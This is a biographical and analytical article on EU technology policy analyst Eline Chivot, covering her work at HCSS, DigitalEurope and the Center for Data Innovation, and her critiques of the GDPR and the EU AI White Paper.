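# Eline Chivot: Career and Work in EU Technology Policy

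## Education and early career in The Hague and Brussels

Eline Chivot is a policy analyst in Brussels who works on EU technology regulation. She studied in Sweden and France. Her first known post was at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch security and defence research institute, which published reports under her name in 2013 and 2014. She then worked for DigitalEurope, a Brussels trade association for the digital technology industry, before she joined the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank on data and technology policy affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. She led the Center's Brussels office and argued there that EU data law would hold back European AI. She published on data law and AI at the Center in 2019, and was still there in August 2020 according to ITIF's *Meet these 12 incredible women advancing artificial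 intelligence tech Europe* (2020). By 2022 she was a senior adviser at the European People's Party (EPP), which unites European centre-right parties, according to a speaker profile from the conference organiser GLOBSEC. An undated speaker page, LibertyCon's *Eline Chivot*, lists a later post as policy analyst at the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

### How the EU makes its laws

Chivot later addressed much of her writing to officials while a law was still being prepared or reviewed, so the order of the legislative steps matters.

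With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. When Chivot worked at the Center, the Commission usually began with an inception impact assessment, a document of a few pages that set out the options for a planned law and invited public comment. A longer public consultation followed, often with a questionnaire. On large subjects, the Commission sometimes published a White Paper first to test its general approach. It then published a draft law with an assessment of the likely costs and benefits.

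The draft goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Each amends the text, and negotiators from both meet with the Commission to agree on a common version, which Parliament and Council must then both adopt. The process often takes years. A regulation binds people and firms across the EU directly, while a directive sets aims that each country must write into its own law. The Commission also reviews major laws after they take effect, which gives critics another chance to seek changes.

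Think tanks and trade associations do not vote on EU laws, but both answer consultations, publish papers, hold events and meet officials. Early comments tend to be the easiest way to change a law, because the Commission has not yet committed itself to a text. The two kinds of organisation can look similar from outside, but they answer to different people. A trade association presents the positions its members have agreed on, while a think tank publishes its analysts' research and recommendations under its own name, usually with money from foundations, companies or governments.

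Chivot's early work on technology deals most often with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The Commission proposed it in January 2012, Parliament and Council adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, and it applies to firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use such data. Consent is the best known, and others include a contract with the person and the organisation's own "legitimate interests". The organisation must collect data for a stated purpose, not reuse them for an incompatible one, and keep no more than it needs. National data protection authorities enforce the rules and can fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

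Two parts of the GDPR particularly affect AI. Developers often train systems on large stores of data originally collected for another reason, and the GDPR limits this through its rules on the purpose and quantity of data use. Article 22 restricts automated decision-making, in which a computer system makes decisions about a person without human involvement. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. These decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in.

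### Degrees from Sweden and France

Chivot's published profiles mostly agree on what she studied for her master's degrees, but less so on where. According to the most specific account, in a 2020 speaker profile from the cybersecurity conference CYBERSEC Forum, she studied political science and economics at Sciences Po Lille, and strategic management and business administration at the University of Lille, both to master's level. European Leadership Network's *Eline Chivot* and AI Summit London's *Eline Chivot* give the same account in the same words.

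Center for Data Innovation's *Eline Chivot*, a staff page from her former employer, assigns the subjects in the same way but shortens the first institution to "Sciences Po". Two other profiles, IAPP's *Eline Chivot* (from an association of privacy professionals) and Bruegel's *External speakers* (from a Brussels economics think tank), list all four subjects together and name "Sciences Po in France" as the only institution. The shortened name can mislead because "Sciences Po" alone normally means the institute in Paris, and Sciences Po Lille is a separate school.

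The International Center for Law & Economics' *Eline Chivot* differs from the other profiles. It is undated but mentions her Commission post, so it must be among the later ones. It lists a "double master's" in political science and in management and business administration, all from Sciences Po Lille, and omits economics and the University of Lille. It is also the only profile that lists a first degree, a bachelor's from Linnaeus University in Sweden.

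The version that splits her degrees between Sciences Po Lille and the University of Lille seems the best supported. The Center's page supports the University of Lille part, and no profile places her in Paris. However, the profiles share so much wording that they probably all derive from one biography, which makes the evidence weaker than the number of pages suggests. A double degree taught by two institutions may explain both versions, though this is a guess. Only one page lists the Swedish degree. Nothing contradicts it, since the other profiles list only master's degrees and give no years for them.

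### Security research at HCSS

HCSS, founded in 2003, does commissioned research on defence, conflict and geopolitics for governments and companies. Chivot worked there as a policy analyst on defence, security and economic policy, for "several years" according to CYBERSEC Forum. No profile gives a start or end date, so her time there can only be estimated from her publications.

Chivot's earliest firmly dated HCSS publication, *The European Labor Market and Technology* (Usanov and Chivot, 2013), covers employment, inequality and productivity. She and Usanov wrote it for Strategy & Change, a programme that HCSS ran with the Dutch applied research organisation TNO to work out what policies governments would need for coming global changes. She was therefore already writing about technology while she worked at a security institute. Her latest HCSS publication is a book chapter on methods for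 studying the future, *Towards Foresight 3.0*. In it, Spiegeleire, Duijne and Chivot (2016) asked what could serve the study of the future as evidence serves the study of the past and present, and presented an HCSS method for exploring forecasts written in many languages. The chapter lists Chivot at HCSS, but it may have been written long before it was published, so it does not show that she still worked there in 2016.

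The institute's annual report for the Dutch government is the best guide to the work itself. After a 2010 defence review, the government decided it needed to improve its "strategic anticipation" and set up a Strategic Monitor, to which public and private bodies contribute. HCSS wrote its contributions for the ministries of Defence, Foreign Affairs, and Security and Justice. In 2011 and 2012 these were broad surveys of the security environment. From 2013 the institute alternated such surveys with closer studies of a few topics, which it and the ministries chose from the previous year's survey.

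Chivot, Galdiga and colleagues (2014), in *Strategic Monitor 2014*, took up four such topics:

- the growing assertiveness of China and Russia;
- "pivot states", meaning countries with military, economic or ideological assets that several great powers want, about two dozen of which the team tracked over thirty years;
- the changing division of labour between states and non-state actors, from charities to terrorist groups;
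- the vulnerability of states in the Middle East and North Africa, which the team traced along four paths to conflict: political turmoil, economic and social hardship, dependence on fuel exports, and religious or ethnic tension.

The team conceded that the result was bound to look gloomy, since it had picked the topics because they seemed dangerous.

Chivot is listed first among the Monitor's fourteen authors only because the list is alphabetical. She co-wrote the chapter on China and Russia, which HCSS also published separately. Its byline lists her second of five, after Stephan De Spiegeleire, who was also one of the Monitor's editors. It does not show what each author contributed.

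The chapter criticised how scholars had debated whether China or Russia had become more assertive. Each side cited events that supported its view, and neither looked back far enough to tell a new trend from a return to normal. The team wanted a count that others could repeat, which required a definition of assertiveness. The only formal one it found came from the Harvard China scholar Alastair Iain Johnston, who defined assertiveness by the costs a country threatens to impose on others, but the team preferred to define it by power. HCSS's *Assessing Assertions of Assertiveness* (2014) defines a country as becoming more assertive when it increases either the power it shows through its actions ("factual" assertiveness) or the power it claims in words ("rhetorical" assertiveness). The study treated other countries' perceptions as a separate matter and did not examine them.

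The main source was GDELT, a public database that uses software to extract events from newspaper articles going back to 1979. The team sorted the relevant event types into twelve categories, according to whether they were positive or neutral, or negative; rhetorical (words) or factual (deeds); and diplomatic, economic or military. For example, a threat to break off relations counts as negative, rhetorical and diplomatic, and a delivery of military aid counts as positive, factual and military. The team checked the results against foreign ministry websites, academic articles published in 2013, and statistics such as military spending.

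China's assertiveness, as measured using GDELT, had risen by about 50% since 1980 and Russia's by about 20%. Russia's level was roughly twice China's in 1990 and still higher in 2013. In both countries, assertive actions had increased more than assertive rhetoric. The sharpest change was in China's negative military actions, which nearly doubled in the decade to 2013. From this, the paper concluded that the danger of a confrontation like the Cuban Missile Crisis might be growing again.

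These figures are shares of reported foreign action, so they could shift because newspapers changed what they covered as well as because governments changed what they did. The totals also combine friendly and hostile acts, and HCSS noted that non-confrontational acts still predominated. The Russian military figures fit the headline poorly. HCSS found that Russia's military assertiveness had fallen slightly since 2003, and in its summary it acknowledged "a more mixed picture" there. The seizure of Crimea later made the topic look well chosen, but the study could not measure it because the data stop in August 2013, months before it happened.

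The study was also limited to China and Russia, although the team found that academic writing linked assertiveness with the United States far more often than with either country. HCSS chose this restriction in consultation with the ministries funding the study and because of the project's limited scope. The chapter is therefore evidence that both countries became more assertive, but not that they did so more than other powers. HCSS later extended the work to Europe, India and the United States and found a less uniform picture than many had expected, although negative military actions had again risen noticeably.

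### Industry relations at DigitalEurope

Chivot's next known employer was DigitalEurope, where she managed the association's relations with representatives of the digital technology industry "in Europe and beyond", according to the European Leadership Network. The profiles list the job between HCSS and the Center but give no dates or more detailed description of it.

A person in this kind of post usually connects member companies with the staff who deal with the EU institutions. The work involves finding out what members want from a planned law, bringing them into working groups, and telling them what officials are likely to do next. Members often disagree, because a rule that burdens one firm may help its competitor, and the association can lobby effectively only once they have agreed on a position.

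Two later examples, neither involving Chivot, illustrate DIGITALEUROPE's work. *Elevating EU innovation through strategic investments and collaboration* (2024), a position paper, calls for significant investment in research and innovation. It carries the association's number in the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that seek to influence EU policy. The association also brings officials and industry together. At one of its Brussels conferences, Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital policy department, promised "no new regulation" from that department for five years, to gasps and some doubtful smiles, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

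The Center for Data Innovation's staff page did not name Chivot's two earlier employers, describing HCSS as "a leading think tank" and DigitalEurope as "one of Brussels' largest trade associations". Other profiles name them, including those GLOBSEC published in 2022 and 2023. None of these profiles lists the laws she dealt with at DigitalEurope, so it is not known whether she worked on the GDPR before she began to criticise it at the Center.

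## Joining the Center for Data Innovation and the 2019 reports on data law and AI

Eline Chivot joined the Center for Data Innovation in November 2018, about six months after the GDPR began to apply. She spent much of the following year criticising the law, usually with colleagues.

### The Center and its funding

ITIF set up the Center in 2013 to work on data policy. ITIF, which dates from 2006 and calls itself nonpartisan, supports no party but takes sides on policy. In its statement of principles, it calls innovation "almost always a force for good" and opposes policies that inhibit it. It also considers it almost always harmful for policies to put individual self-interest above the wider public interest, including when they are made on behalf of consumers. The GDPR works largely by giving individuals rights over their data, so the Center was likely to criticize it.

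The Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center* mentions corporations, charitable foundations and individuals as supporters but names none. ITIF's *Our Supporters* names everyone who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, except those who asked to stay anonymous. The current list includes Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with drug companies, trade associations and a few family foundations. It gives no amounts and is not the 2019 list, so it does not show who funded the Center's work in Chivot's time. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* records one grant from that period, $100,000 in general support over two years, awarded in November 2020.

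ITIF says its code of ethics protects its editorial independence. But several of the listed companies hold a lot of personal data and would gain from looser rules on its use. That seems a good reason to check the Center's evidence closely, but not to dismiss it.

The Center opened its Brussels programme on 17 November 2015 under Paul MacDonnell. According to Joshua New's *Center for Data Innovation Launches European Policy Program* (2015), MacDonnell had headed policy and EU affairs at the trade body Insurance Ireland and co-founded an economic policy think tank in Dublin. Robert Atkinson, president of ITIF, said in its announcement that Europe needed "an impartial source of expert research and analysis".

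By early 2018, Nick Wallace was writing most of the Center's commentary on Europe. ITIF's *Nick Wallace* describes him as a former senior policy analyst who had earlier covered government technology for the consultancy Ovum. His last article in the Center's European archive is dated 14 August 2018.

### Appointment in November 2018

*Center for Data Innovation Welcomes Eline Chivot to Lead Brussels Office*, by Chivot and Castro, announced her arrival as a senior policy analyst. The notice is undated, but the Center's archive lists it under 4 November 2018. Although the year is not in doubt, the day may be off by one, since 4 November was a Sunday and the archive lists a March 2018 report one day before its cover date. Chivot's first article under her own name, on privacy regulators who both advise companies and punish them, followed on 17 November.

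In the notice, the Center's director, Daniel Castro, called her "a rising star in the Brussels tech policy scene". He expected her to advise policymakers on data protection, digital taxes and the regulation of online platforms. Castro, who was also a vice president of ITIF, became her main co-author. He had earlier audited IT security at US federal agencies for the Government Accountability Office. He has since become ITIF's president, according to his biography in *Who Is Winning The Global AI Race*.

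Chivot and Castro's first joint work on AI came in February 2019, when they sent the Commission's expert group on AI their recommendations on its draft ethics guidelines. A few days later, they published an opinion piece on Euronews, *The EU's "softball" approach to Artificial Intelligence will lose to China's "hardball"* (2019), in which they warned that China was planning to overtake the Western economies and was spending heavily to do so. Their later reports also described a race between three powers.

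### The case against the GDPR

In their main joint work, *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR to Remain Competitive* (13 May 2019), Chivot and Castro argued that companies increasingly depend on AI and that AI depends on data, so a law that makes personal data scarce will leave European firms behind American and Asian ones. They accepted that Europe needed a common privacy law and asked for the GDPR to be amended, not repealed. In their view, the drafters had failed to consider AI because drafting began in 2014, before most people had heard of machine learning. But the Commission had published its proposal in January 2012, and this earlier date, if anything, helps their point.

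Chivot and Castro began with the limits in Article 5 on the purpose and quantity of data collection. They objected that firms often cannot tell in advance which data will prove valuable, and that much of the value comes from combining data sets collected for different reasons. Their example was BenevolentAI, a British company that searches clinical trials and scientific papers for possible drugs.

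This example is weaker than the general argument. Scientific papers contain little personal data, and the GDPR is more lenient toward research than the report suggests. Article 5 says that reusing data for scientific research or statistics does not conflict with the original purpose if the organisation applies certain safeguards. Chivot and Castro wrote as if reuse always required fresh consent, although the law also allows it for compatible purposes. Their objection is stronger for ordinary commercial AI, where a company trains a system on customer records and then uses it to make decisions about the same customers, because the allowance for statistics does not cover such decisions.

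#### A loan decided by software

The report's own example of an automated decision is a loan. Suppose a bank wants software to accept or refuse applications without any staff. The rules then apply as follows:

1. The bank trains the software on years of account records. It collected these to run the accounts, so it must show that credit scoring is compatible with that purpose or find another legal ground.
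2. The software refuses an applicant with no human involved, so Article 22 applies and the bank needs one of its three exceptions: contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent.
3. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can ask for an employee to intervene, explain their side and contest the result.
4. Under Articles 13 to 15, the bank must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

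Chivot and Castro objected mainly to the third step. The bank has to keep a manual process alongside the automatic one, which removes much of the reason to automate. EU guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a quick signature is not enough. More sophisticated systems also take longer to check. They concluded that firms would go back to human decisions even where software was more accurate.

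How much this costs depends on how many people ask for a review, and Chivot and Castro gave no estimate. In an invented but plausible example, a bank that receives 100,000 applications a year might refuse 30,000. If 5% of the refused applicants ask for a review and each review takes an hour, the bank needs 1,500 hours of work, or about one full-time employee. A bank that cannot use any of the exceptions needs a person in all 100,000 decisions, which at an hour each would take about sixty employees.

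The argument therefore depends heavily on how easily a company can use the exceptions, which the 2019 report does not mention. In an earlier Center report, *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI*, Wallace and Castro (2018) described the exceptions for contract and consent, and complained that the EU's data protection advisory group tended to interpret the law restrictively. If they were right about the regulators, the higher cost is more likely.

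Defenders of Article 22 argue that someone refused a loan may not know that the bank has a wrong address or another person's debt in their file, and that a review can reveal the error. Software can also repeat one mistake across thousands of applications before anyone notices. Chivot and Castro replied that human decisions can be more biased and harder to understand than automatic ones, yet someone refused by a clerk gets no equivalent right. They wanted legal protections to depend on how serious a decision is, regardless of whether a person or software made it, for example through a right to appeal any credit decision.

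This is probably the best idea in the report. It would protect more people than Article 22 does, and a bank would no longer have a legal reason to prefer a clerk. However, it might not save the bank money, since the bank would also have to hear appeals against clerks' decisions. It also works only if the EU creates the new right when it removes the old one.

#### Explanations and compliance costs

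Chivot and Castro thought the duty to explain was sometimes impossible to meet. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said of neural networks that even experts "don't understand exactly how they work". They therefore expected companies to avoid the most advanced systems, even when these were safer or more accurate.

How serious this is depends on what counts as an explanation. The EU guidelines they quoted do not necessarily require a company to disclose its full algorithm, but it must disclose enough for a person to understand the reasons for the decision. A bank can often say which facts counted against an applicant without tracing every calculation. In a footnote, Chivot and Castro acknowledged a debate over whether the GDPR creates a "right to explanation" at all, because the clearest statement of such a right is in a non-binding part of the law. Wallace and Castro had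 claimed that transparent systems are less accurate, and therefore less fair. This may be true in some uses, but a lender cannot tell from either claim how much accuracy it would lose.

The last part of the case concerned costs. The report put the initial cost of compliance for the world's 500 largest companies at $7.8 billion, or about $16 million each, citing a magazine article by Castro and another Center analyst, Michael McLaughlin. That figure covers the whole of the GDPR, so it is little evidence of the costs specific to AI. The report argued more persuasively that a company facing very large fines may avoid even lawful uses of data if it cannot predict how regulators will read a vague rule.

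### Five reforms, most of them from 2018

Chivot and Castro took much of this from the report Wallace and Castro had published in March 2018, including the loan example, the guidelines on human review and most of the recommendations. Wallace and Castro had listed nine effects of the GDPR on AI. They expected one, the right to move one's data to another company, to help competition, although at a cost. The 2019 report concentrated on fewer provisions and added a survey of what member states were doing, such as France's plans to share data in sectors like health and a British proposal for "data trusts", which are reusable agreements for sharing data. It proposed five changes:

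- **Data use in the public interest.** Wallace and Castro had asked national governments to make broad use of their power to exempt such uses. Chivot and Castro wanted an independent EU advisory body to authorise them, so that an exemption would apply in every member state.
- **Reuse of data.** In 2018 the Center wanted to allow reuse unless it posed a "significant" risk to the person. In 2019 it asked for this only where the risk was "minimal", which is a more cautious proposal. Both versions excluded transfers to another organisation.
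- **Automated decisions.** Both reports would remove the general right to human review and apply the same standards to people and software.
- **Explanations.** Companies would only have to give basic information about how a system works and what data it uses. Some lawyers already read the law this way.
- **Fines.** Regulators would set them in proportion to the harm done and the company's degree of fault. The GDPR already tells regulators to weigh both, so the change would matter mainly if it lowered the maximum.

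The 2019 report dropped three earlier requests: to narrow the right to have data erased, to let companies recover some of the cost of moving very large data sets for customers, and to set clearer standards for removing names and other identifying details from data.

Castro and Chivot published a short version for the privacy professionals' association IAPP about a year after the GDPR took effect. It made the same case and proposed the same five reforms. They described Article 22 slightly more carefully, as applying to "significant" decisions, and left out the claim about lost jobs.

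In *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*, a study for the European Parliament, Sartor and Lagioia (2020) concluded, though not in reply to the Center, that organisations can use AI in ways consistent with the GDPR but that the law gives them too little guidance. In a briefing with the same title, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2020) acknowledged a tension between the full use of AI and the principles Chivot and Castro had criticised, including limits on the purposes of data use, the amount of data and automated decisions, but thought that interpretation could manage it. The Center had therefore identified a real problem, but its claim that only amendments could solve it was much more open to dispute.

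### The figure of 39,000 jobs

The May report claims that the GDPR reduced investment in European start-ups, "costing Europe up to 39,000 jobs". The footnote cites a Forbes article, but the estimate comes from *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jia, Jin and Wagman.

The three economists compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. Deals in both places had followed similar trends until about May 2018, so the economists attributed the gap that opened afterwards to the GDPR. Relative to the United States, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%.

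To turn this into a number of jobs, they estimated the investment that firms up to three years old would lose in a year and divided it by the amount such firms raise per employee. Their data gave staff numbers only in bands, such as 1 to 10, so they used a low and a high value, $123,000 and $1.02 million per employee per year. Their results imply a yearly loss of about $4.8 billion, which gives 4,705 jobs using the high value and 38,931 using the low one. A second method gave a range of 3,604 to 29,819, which they used in their introduction.

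"Up to 39,000" is therefore the top of the higher of two ranges, and the top of each range is eight times the bottom. The economists called the calculation "back-of-the-envelope". It estimates jobs that the missing investment would have supported, not layoffs, and it projects a full year from about four months of data. They also warned that the comparison would exaggerate the effect if investors had moved money from Europe to the United States, because the American figures would rise as the European ones fell. It would understate the effect if investors had become more reluctant everywhere.

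ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) had already combined the study's two percentages into a drop of more than 50% in total funding. The arithmetic is correct, but one of the study's direct estimates of the total was a drop of only 26.5%.

Later in 2019, Chivot's *What the Evidence Shows About the Impact of the GDPR* collected findings under ten headings, from compliance costs to consumer trust. It stated that the fall in investment "could" eliminate up to about 30,000 jobs a year. This claim is better worded and uses the lower range, but it still gives only the maximum.

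The GDPR probably did reduce investment in European start-ups, but later research gives only weak support for a figure near 39,000 jobs. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), the journal version of the same study, still found a fall in European deals, but its abstract does not mention jobs. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a follow-up by the same economists and Mario Leccese, which covers 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. American-led deals in the EU fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and American investment fell by about $1.6 billion a year, though the decline eased over time. The team found no statistically significant fall in deals by EU investors.

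### The August 2019 comparison of China, the EU and the United States

In August 2019 Chivot, Castro and the research analyst McLaughlin published *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, a Center for Data Innovation report comparing the United States, China and the EU in AI. The report gave the United States 44.2 points out of 100, China 32.3 and the EU 23.5. The United States led in four of the six categories (talent, research, development and hardware) and China led in the other two (adoption and data).

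The team gave each measure a value of two to five points and usually divided the points among the regions in proportion to their shares. For example, China had 219 of the supercomputers counted, the United States 116 and the EU 92. If that measure is worth two points, China gets about 1, the United States 0.5 and the EU 0.4. Where the team could not find comparable numbers, it ranked the three regions and gave points by rank.

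The scores depend on weights the team chose using its own judgment and on some EU figures it estimated from partial data. The EU had about 43,000 AI researchers and the United States 28,500, but the United States scored higher on talent, 6.7 points to 6.2, partly because it had more authors at major AI conferences. When the scores are adjusted for the size of the workforce, the United States stays first and rises to 58.2 points, the EU moves from third to second with 24.3, and China falls to third with 17.5.

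In a statement that VentureBeat quoted, Chivot said there was "a clear disconnect" between Europe's talent and its development and adoption of AI. She called for policies to keep researchers in Europe, help companies grow and reform the rules on data. AI start-ups in the United States and in China each raised more in 2017 alone than those in the EU did from 2016 to 2018, which supports her description but does not establish that data law caused the problem. The GDPR applied only for the last seven months of that period, so most of the gap must have other causes.

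The ranking also counted the United Kingdom as part of the EU, which it left five months later. The UK supplied nearly a fifth of the EU's AI researchers in the comparison.

Castro and McLaughlin updated the comparison in 2021 without Chivot. *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro, 2021) again ranked the United States first, China second and the EU third, but found that China had closed part of the gap and the EU had fallen further behind. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index shows the same order on at least one measure, the number of notable AI models in 2024, with 40 from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe.

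## Responses to the EU's plans for AI and online platforms in 2020

In 2020 the Commission began planning laws on AI, data sharing and online platforms, and Chivot spent much of the year responding to those plans. She wrote or co-wrote seven submissions to the Commission between May and September. The Center for Data Innovation's archive lists seven interviews, three consultation responses, three opinion articles and two event summaries under her name from 22 July to 22 September. ITIF's staff page lists three more articles from those weeks, on 5G networks, short-term rentals and gig work, and links her to nine events that year.

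Most of the interviews were friendly conversations with technology executives. In *5 Q’s for Lior Hakim, CTO of Hour One*, Chivot called the company's AI-generated replicas of real people "extremely beneficial and valuable" before asking about deepfakes. Hakim replied that Hour One marks its videos as synthetic and lets the people it copies stop appearing at any time. *5 Q’s for Anthony Beverina, CSO of Socially Determined* covered a company that predicts health risks by combining clinical records with commercial data on people's lives. Chivot had argued in 2019 that the GDPR discourages this kind of combination, but she asked Beverina no questions about privacy.

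### What the AI White Paper proposed

The European Commission's AI White Paper, published on 19 February 2020, proposed binding requirements only for "high-risk" uses of AI. To count as high-risk, a use would normally have to be in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and also be risky in itself. A hospital's appointment system would therefore normally be exempt from the requirements. Recruitment, uses that affect workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, would count as high-risk in any sector.

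The Commission suggested several duties for high-risk uses:

- training data broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to avoid discrimination;
- records of the data and of how the developer built and tested the system;
- clear information about the system's purpose, limits and expected accuracy;
- reliable results, and resistance to attempts to manipulate the system;
- human oversight, which could mean approval before a decision takes effect, review afterwards, or a stop button.

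The most disputed proposal was a "prior conformity assessment", a check that a system meets the requirements before it goes on the market. Assessors could test the system and examine its algorithms and training data. A developer whose system failed might have to retrain it in the EU, and systems that continue to learn might need repeated checks. The rules would apply equally to foreign companies. The Commission suggested a voluntary quality label for all other uses.

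The Commission listed five problems with existing law. Because many AI systems are opaque, it can be hard to prove a breach of the rules. EU safety law covered software sold as part of a product, but it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own, and it generally did not cover services. Safety law also focused on risks present at the time of sale, although an AI system can change afterwards. It could be unclear who was responsible when someone other than the producer added AI to a product later. AI could bring risks that the law did not explicitly address, such as cyberattacks or a lost connection.

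### What the Center accepted and opposed

In *EU Should Be Building Connections, Not Walls*, Chivot (2020) responded to the White Paper on the day it came out. She welcomed the Commission's plans for digital skills, data security and access to valuable data sets, but thought it had chosen "the right goal but the wrong tactics". She argued that a new law would raise costs for businesses that use AI. She pointed out that the Commission acknowledged how much safety and liability law already applied, and attributed the calls for more to "unjustified fears about AI". She thought industry standards and best practices would address those fears better. Her statement left out the gaps in existing law that the Commission had listed, which were the main legal argument for acting.

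In her June *Response to the European Commission’s Consultation on the White Paper*, Chivot (2020) accused the Commission of contradicting itself by promising to avoid overly prescriptive rules and then proposing measures that would slow AI down. She objected to its use of the precautionary principle, its "unrealistic requirements" on AI systems and its conformity checks. She also thought it focused too narrowly on trustworthy and ethical AI and did not emphasise data quality. This last complaint is surprising, since training data came first among the Commission's requirements. She may have wanted public measures to improve data rather than duties on developers, but that is a guess.

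The response asked for a proportionate approach based on the "innovation principle", the idea that lawmakers should consider how their rules affect innovation. It also asked for legal certainty, lower costs, more dialogue with industry and cooperation with other democracies. Ambur (2020) copied two more specific passages from the full text to a mailing list. The first said the Commission should rely on voluntary industry practices and consider new rules only in high-risk cases with "clear evidence of consumer harm". The second warned that the EU would isolate itself by acting alone, and needed allies if it wanted its values to prevail over China's.

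The Center therefore accepted that high-risk uses might need special rules, but only after someone had shown that consumers had suffered harm. The Commission's White Paper required just a significant risk. The Center's approach would avoid needless rules where harm is rare and easy to put right, but it works less well where harm is serious or takes years to detect.

Chivot is the only author named on the June response, but the Center submitted it, so its positions are best read as the Center's. The Center for Data Innovation's *Response to the European Commission’s Consultation on the European Strategy for Data* (2020), which she had also signed, opens with "On behalf of the Center for Data Innovation". Her February statement, which agrees closely with the June response, is better evidence of her own views, although the Center issued that too.

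ITIF's own *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission’s White Paper* (2020) did not carry Chivot's name and went into more detail about conformity checks. It argued that the checks would act as a trade barrier, partly because EU law requires the bodies that test products to be located in a member state, and that other countries might then copy the system and use it against European firms. ITIF also pointed to the EU's recent rules on medical devices, for which there were too few standards and testing bodies. That is probably the most useful objection in either response, because a mandatory check that nobody is available to carry out can keep good products off the market. ITIF accepted that government-approved tests might suit some applications. DigitalEurope (2020), Chivot's former employer, also doubted that prior checks would work well and wanted narrowly targeted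 rules.

In July, the Commission set out its options for a law in an inception impact assessment. The Commission could encourage industry to regulate itself, create a voluntary label, impose binding requirements, or combine these. Binding requirements could cover one category such as biometric identification, all high-risk uses, or all AI. Writing for the Center in September, Chivot commented on each of the four options in *Response to the European Commission’s Roadmap on Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The Center's published summary does not name a preferred option. Judging by the June response, the Center would have liked self-regulation best and binding rules for all AI least.

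Neither Chivot's February statement nor the Center's summaries of its two responses mention catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of an advanced AI system. The June summary acknowledges "risks associated with the technology" but doesn't specify them. ITIF discussed bias and discrimination, and argued that critics often overstate the likelihood of both. The Commission's idea of safety also mostly concerned risks from products and services: injury, cyberattacks, faulty data and violations of individual rights. The fears Chivot called "unjustified" were therefore probably about these everyday harms.

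### The consumer case for stricter rules

BEUC (2020), the European federation of consumer organisations, which is partly funded by the EU, also responded to the White Paper in June. It supported a new law and agreed that the rules should depend on risk, but found the Commission's plan too narrow. The definition of high risk was circular, since it depended on "significant risks" that the Commission had not defined. The list of sectors could leave out financial services, home assistants and social media feeds. Companies in different sectors could also face different rules for making the same decision by the same method.

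BEUC wanted basic duties, such as transparency, for every algorithmic system, with stricter duties as the potential harm increased. Independent bodies would check high-risk systems before sale, and authorities would inspect them afterwards. As a last resort, the EU could ban a use. BEUC thought companies should not be allowed to sell systems that claim to read emotions from faces until they had shown that the practice was not harmful.

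The two organisations criticised the White Paper for opposite reasons. The Center complained that the Commission "unwisely embraces the precautionary principle", while BEUC thought the lack of a precautionary approach was one of the paper's major weaknesses. Each was partly right, because the Commission wanted checks before sale for high-risk uses and almost no new rules for the rest. Their underlying disagreement was over whether regulators should wait for evidence of harm, as the Center wanted, or companies should have to show that risky systems were safe before selling them, as BEUC wanted.

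BEUC had some evidence that waiting could cause harm. It cited a healthcare algorithm that had been in use for years before researchers discovered its racial bias. ITIF had argued that market forces would stop flawed systems from spreading widely. One case does not show how often markets fail to do this, but it suggests that they might fail because the patients who are harmed do not buy the software.

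They also disagreed about automated decisions. Chivot and Castro had proposed in 2019 to remove the general right to human review, while BEUC wanted consumers to be able to challenge such decisions even when a human had helped make them. But both thought a person's rights should not depend on whether software had decided alone.

### The December conference

The Center for Data Innovation's *European AI Policy Conference* reports on an online event that the Center held on 1 December 2020. On one panel, Chivot said that many member states still had no national digitalisation strategy and that some had given little support to the EU's "digital innovation hubs", which help companies adopt new technology. The panel supported a risk-based approach with a narrow definition of high risk, and agreed that heavy or premature regulation would be a missed opportunity.

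That agreement is weak evidence of what experts in general thought. Facebook, Google, Visa and Workday were among the fifteen sponsors and also supplied speakers, and the report lists no speaker from a consumer or digital-rights group. But the Center also invited people who disagreed with it. Gabriele Mazzini, a legal officer at the Commission, told another panel that existing law did not cover some uses of AI and in other cases covered a product but not its software. These were among the gaps that Chivot's February statement had left out.

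### Platforms, rentals and gig work

On 30 June the Center for Data Innovation responded to two Commission plans for online platforms. According to the Center's archive, Castro and Chivot wrote the response on digital services, which concerned platforms' responsibilities for what users post and sell. In April they had argued that the platforms' action against COVID-19 disinformation showed the value of "co-regulation", in which companies and public authorities share the work.

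Chivot alone signed the response on ex-ante regulation, which sets rules for firms in advance rather than relying on competition cases brought after harm is alleged. According to ITIF's summary, the EU should address "the real hurdles to its competitiveness" instead of adding rules. The summary recommends completing the single market for digital services, investing in the digitalisation of businesses and basing any intervention on evidence about companies' conduct.

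Her opinion articles that summer applied similar reasoning to particular companies. In June she opposed a proposed French rival to Airbnb, arguing that it was misguided industrial policy and would add nothing for consumers. In September she argued that local limits on short-term rentals hurt competitiveness, consumer choice and the recovery from the pandemic. ITIF's summary of that article does not mention housing costs, the usual reason cities give for such limits. In August, after Uber and Lyft had threatened to stop operating in California over a law that would make many drivers employees, she argued that gig work needed an alternative to the old choice between employee and contractor. She warned that a shutdown would mean less work for drivers and fewer options for customers.

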